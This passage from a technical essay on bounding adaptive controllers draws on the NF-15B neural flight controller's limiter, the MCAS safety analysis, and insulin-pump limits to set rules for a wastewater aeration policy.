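| Drift rate after that | 90 | 500 |
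| Fixed range limit (degrees/s²) | 300 | 775 |
| Time allowed at an edge (seconds) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The drift rate starts low because the network has almost nothing to correct until the crew triggers the simulated failure. The engineers then let the window move faster, and they know in advance when and why they will do so.

Suppose that the pitch command has been steady at zero, so the window runs from −52 to +52. The rule gives these results for the slowest and fastest pitch settings:

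| What the network's command does | Drift rate 1 | Drift rate 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 250 and stays there | 52 gets through; network off after 0.1 s | 52 to 61 gets through; network off after 0.1 s |
| Grows by 142 every second | meets the edge after 0.37 s | meets the edge after 1 s |
| Grows by 60 every second | meets the edge after 0.88 s | never meets the edge; reaches the range limit after 5 s |
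| Swings quickly between −20 and +20 | passes unchanged | passes unchanged |

A steadily growing command reaches the edge after Δ / (growth rate − R) seconds, or never if it grows more slowly than R. The limiter therefore responds to fast, sustained growth in one direction but not to a small oscillation, however long it lasts.

### What happens at the edge

When the command reaches an edge, the following happens:

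1. The limiter immediately holds the command at the edge, which keeps moving outwards at the drift rate.
2. A counter starts, and the network receives a signal to stop learning.
3. If the command moves back inside the window in time, the counter returns to zero.
4. If the counter reaches its limit, the system switches the network off and the conventional control laws take over.

A command that goes beyond the fixed range limit switches the network off at once.

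Pausing the network's learning while the limiter holds the command prevents a form of windup, because the aircraft's errors during that time do not reflect the network's output.

The delay before switching off prevents needless disengagements. In one of Napolitano and colleagues' simulations, the roll command reached its limit at 15.275 seconds, and the limiter signaled the switch-off at 15.4 seconds. A simulated stabilator failure had ended shortly before, so the network had probably been making a correction that the aircraft no longer needed. A sudden improvement in the plant can therefore push a learned controller to its limit, just as a fault can.

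An earlier version of the design also had a warning level. It calculated two pairs of bounds for each signal from the signal's recent average and standard deviation. Crossing the outer pair often enough within a short period switched the research controller off. Crossing the inner pair set a yellow flag. During normal flight, the research controller could stay on, but the pilot could not start a simulated failure until the flag cleared. If a simulated failure was already active, the flag ended it and left the research controller running.

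The yellow flag resembles the decision at the end of a stage, because the controller keeps its current authority but can't move on to a harder test. The engineers later removed the warning level and cut the number of monitored signals to six, because the full scheme was too complex to validate easily. Monitoring fewer signals risked missing some failures. In one simulated failure, the network's output revealed the problem but the sum of its weights did not, and in another the reverse was true.

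### What switched the network off in flight

Before the flights, Larson and colleagues simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later in each run until they had covered the whole manoeuvre. A 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If any run put more than 80% of the design limit load on part of the aircraft, they did not fly that test unless further analysis showed that the simulated pilot inputs had contributed to the load.

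The flights also built up in stages. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe flying the research controller first without the network, then with it on an undamaged aircraft, and then with simulated failures of increasing severity. For each failure, the pilots first flew without the network. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth describes a later series in which the team made the aircraft progressively less stable. By the time he wrote, they had gone to a setting of −1.75 without the network but only to −1.5 with it.

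The floating limiter caused no needless disengagements in normal flying. Bomben and colleagues report a few when pilots flew aggressively, and Bosworth, in his slides, attributes all the safety disengagements to very aggressive pilot inputs. The engineers had expected something like this, because the design required the pilot to pull the stick back no faster than the window could drift. The disengagement count therefore partly reflected how hard the pilots were flying, much as f in the aeration basin partly reflects the weather.

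The limiter did not detect the main fault, which was that pilots found the aircraft more prone to *pilot-induced oscillation* with the network on and a stabilator locked. In this kind of oscillation, the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging. On the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, one pilot rated the sideways handling 7 in two of the three locked-stabilator tests in formation flight. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues calculate that with a stabilator locked in its normal position, the average rating for precise formation flying worsened from 4 without the network to 5 with it. These averages come from very few flights, but the pilots' comments also describe the oscillation.

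### A weight at its limit

The limits on the weights are a better test of what reaching a limit means. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the first pitch weight, WQ1, generally reached its lower limit of −0.5 in formation flight. They suggest that a higher limit might have improved pitch tracking, and the time spent at the limit, taken alone, would support that.

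Burken and colleagues' later analysis points to a different cause. WQ1 multiplied an input that included the output of the ordinary error-correcting controller. That output and the network's training signal came from the same error, so they usually had the same sign. The weight therefore tended to grow in one direction, even when the error was tiny. The learning rule puts a minus sign in front of the product of these two signals, which is consistent with WQ1 reaching its lower limit.

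Delays made the growth worse. Signals between the network and the flight computer lagged by four to five time steps, or about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, so each stick movement produced an error that the network couldn't remove. The weight grew in response and raised the controller's effective gain until the aircraft oscillated, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster. Burken and colleagues explain that the engineers had added the weight limits, and zones in which the network ignored small errors, to contain this growth. Loosening the limit on WQ1 might have sharpened the pitch response for a while, but it would have let the weight grow further through this cycle.

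Different weights mattered most for the oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The biggest cause of the odd roll response was WQ4, a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. The most useful change was to move another weight, WP1, from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5, which restored the roll response. In flight, WP1 had hardly moved and had stayed well inside its limits, because the roll errors were small enough for the network to ignore.

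The published changes to the network addressed the oscillation and the growing weights, not the limiter's disengagements. In the next version, the engineers removed the controller's output from the network's inputs and replaced the many separate zones for ignoring errors with one per axis. They also changed the yaw controller and the learning rate, and added a term that makes the weights decay. Burken and colleagues report that, with a failed control surface, the aircraft performed significantly better with the new network than with the old one or none.

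The growing weight is a real example of drift in a controller that keeps learning while clamped. Engineers can look for such drift by logging the weights as well as the output. In simulator checks of the new version, several yaw weights were still growing at the end of each test, but they stayed too small to do harm.

### MCAS and the safety analysis for a smaller limit

The Boeing 737 MAX had a control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor measured a high angle between the wing and the airflow. Its rules were fixed rather than learned, but Boeing greatly increased its authority during development.

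In its original design, MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The original design also required both high vertical acceleration and a high angle-of-attack reading before MCAS acted. Boeing dropped the acceleration requirement, so one faulty sensor could then activate it.

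According to the Seattle Times investigation *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019), the safety analysis that Boeing gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still used the figure of 0.6 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had been unaware of the change. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the simulator tests behind Boeing's hazard rating moved the stabiliser as a false activation would, but didn't include the failed sensor or the several cockpit alerts it would trigger.

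The limit also applied to each activation, not to the total, and MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot stopped adjusting the stabiliser. The stabiliser had just under 5 degrees of nose-down travel available. About eight uncorrected activations of 0.6 degrees would have used it up, but two of 2.5 degrees were enough. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times. That crash and a second one five months later killed 346 people.

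An old safety analysis may therefore no longer apply once the clamp is widened. In the aeration basin, any calculation of what happens if the ammonia probe fails high would assume at most 2% extra air, so the engineers need to repeat it for ±5%. If their clamp limits each change and not the total, they also need to include repeated changes in the same direction.

### Insulin pumps that respond to time at a limit

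People with type 1 diabetes need a steady background supply of insulin and extra doses at meals. A *hybrid closed-loop* pump uses a glucose sensor under the skin to adjust the background supply automatically, while the user still enters meals. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose within hours, so the pump's automatic mode keeps the delivery rate between a minimum and a maximum.

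Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump, which US regulators approved in 2016, prompts the user for a finger-prick blood glucose reading after four hours at its maximum delivery rate or two and a half hours at its minimum. If the user doesn't provide one, the pump delivers insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes and then returns to its manual programme.

When an insulin pump runs at its maximum rate for hours, the person may need more insulin, but the sensor may also be reading too high, or a blocked tube may be keeping the insulin from reaching the body. The pump therefore prompts the user for a finger-prick test, which checks the sensor against an independent measurement, instead of raising its own limit.

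It is harder to establish how often these timers end automatic mode. In the main trial before approval, adolescents used automatic mode for a median of about 76% of the time and adults for 88%. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget et al., 2020) followed 92 children and young adults, who used automatic mode 66% of the time in the first month and 51% in the sixth. By then, 30% had stopped using it.

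Lal and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, asked people who had stopped using the system why they had done so. The most common reason, given by 62%, was trouble with the sensor. Others mentioned problems getting supplies or fear of low glucose. These figures don't isolate the time-at-limit rule, so they can't show how many of its interventions caught a real fault. But they do show that people may stop using a system that often needs their help, so an alert that is usually a false alarm can lead them to abandon the controller it protects.

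### AndroidAPS

AndroidAPS is free software that turns a phone into the controller for an insulin pump. Its users set it up themselves, so its developers built in a series of "objectives" that each unlock more automation. The user first sets up the glucose readings, learns the controls and passes a knowledge test. For the next several days, the app only makes recommendations, which the user accepts or rejects by hand.

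When the app first gets control of the pump, a setting called *maximum insulin on board* is zero. This setting limits how much active insulin the app can build up beyond the normal background supply. With the limit at zero, the app can reduce or stop the background insulin when glucose is falling, but it can add insulin only to make up for an earlier reduction. At the next objective, the user raises the limit in small steps. Later objectives add automatic adjustment for the user's sensitivity to insulin, and small automatic doses.

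The developers thus open the clamp only in the less dangerous direction at first. Too little insulin is also harmful, but it usually takes longer to cause an emergency. An aeration policy could start the same way. If the managers worried most about ammonia reaching the river, they could let the policy add air before letting it reduce air.

The objectives depend on elapsed days, knowledge and the user's own results. They don't require the user to check how often the app reached its insulin limit, so a trouble-free week spent entirely at the limit counts as much as any other.

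### What carries over to a process plant

These numbers don't apply to the aeration policy. The NF-15B's pitch command could stay at the edge for 0.1 seconds, or about eight of the controller's time steps. Eight steps of the aeration policy take 40 minutes, but the equal step count is no reason to choose 40 minutes as a limit.

The way NASA's engineers found their number is more useful. They injected the worst command into a simulator and tuned the limiter until the aircraft stayed within its limits. The basin's engineers could do the same by simulating a month and forcing the request to the top of the range at a different half-hour in each of 1,440 runs. Suppose the worst run raised the oxygen by 0.2 mg/L every hour. With a margin of 0.6 mg/L, the basin would reach its limit after three hours, so the controller would have to hand over well before then.

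However, an automatic handover would work badly in the first stage. If the 18 days at the clamps came as ten equal runs, each lasted about 43 hours, and a four-hour timer would have ended all of them. Even a good policy would be expected to spend long periods at a clamp as tight as ±2%. A timer should therefore trigger a check before it triggers a handover. The check would be a laboratory measurement of ammonia, the equivalent of a finger-prick test for someone using an insulin pump.

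A fallback controller carries over well to the basin, because the basin already has a baseline airflow. The fallback may be less ready to take over than an aircraft's conventional control laws if nobody has updated it for a year.

Human backup is weaker at a process plant than it was on the NF-15B. The aircraft's pilot had three ways to switch the network off, and engineers on the ground watched the limiter's flags during the flight. One plant operator may supervise dozens of controllers, and the effects of a bad decision may appear after the operator's shift has ended.

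A gradual build-up can make even attentive people poor judges. One NF-15B pilot first rated a locked stabilator at 6 for large corrections and 5 for precise flying, but on a later flight the same pilot's ratings for the same failure improved to 3 for both. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had learned to compensate, partly by moving the stick diagonally without noticing. Bomben and colleagues suggest inviting guest pilots who haven't flown the milder failures. A plant could ask operators from another shift to judge a new stage, since the usual ones may have learned to work around the policy.

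NASA's engineers also had a far better model of their aircraft than engineers at a sewage works usually have of their plant, and its predictions still had errors. The loss of stability they simulated in flight was milder than the model had predicted, so the early tests showed less benefit from the network than they had hoped.

The yellow flag from the early design doesn't need such a model. If the policy's requests push in one direction for longer than expected, the basin's managers could let it continue at its present clamp width but refuse to widen the clamp until somebody has explained why.
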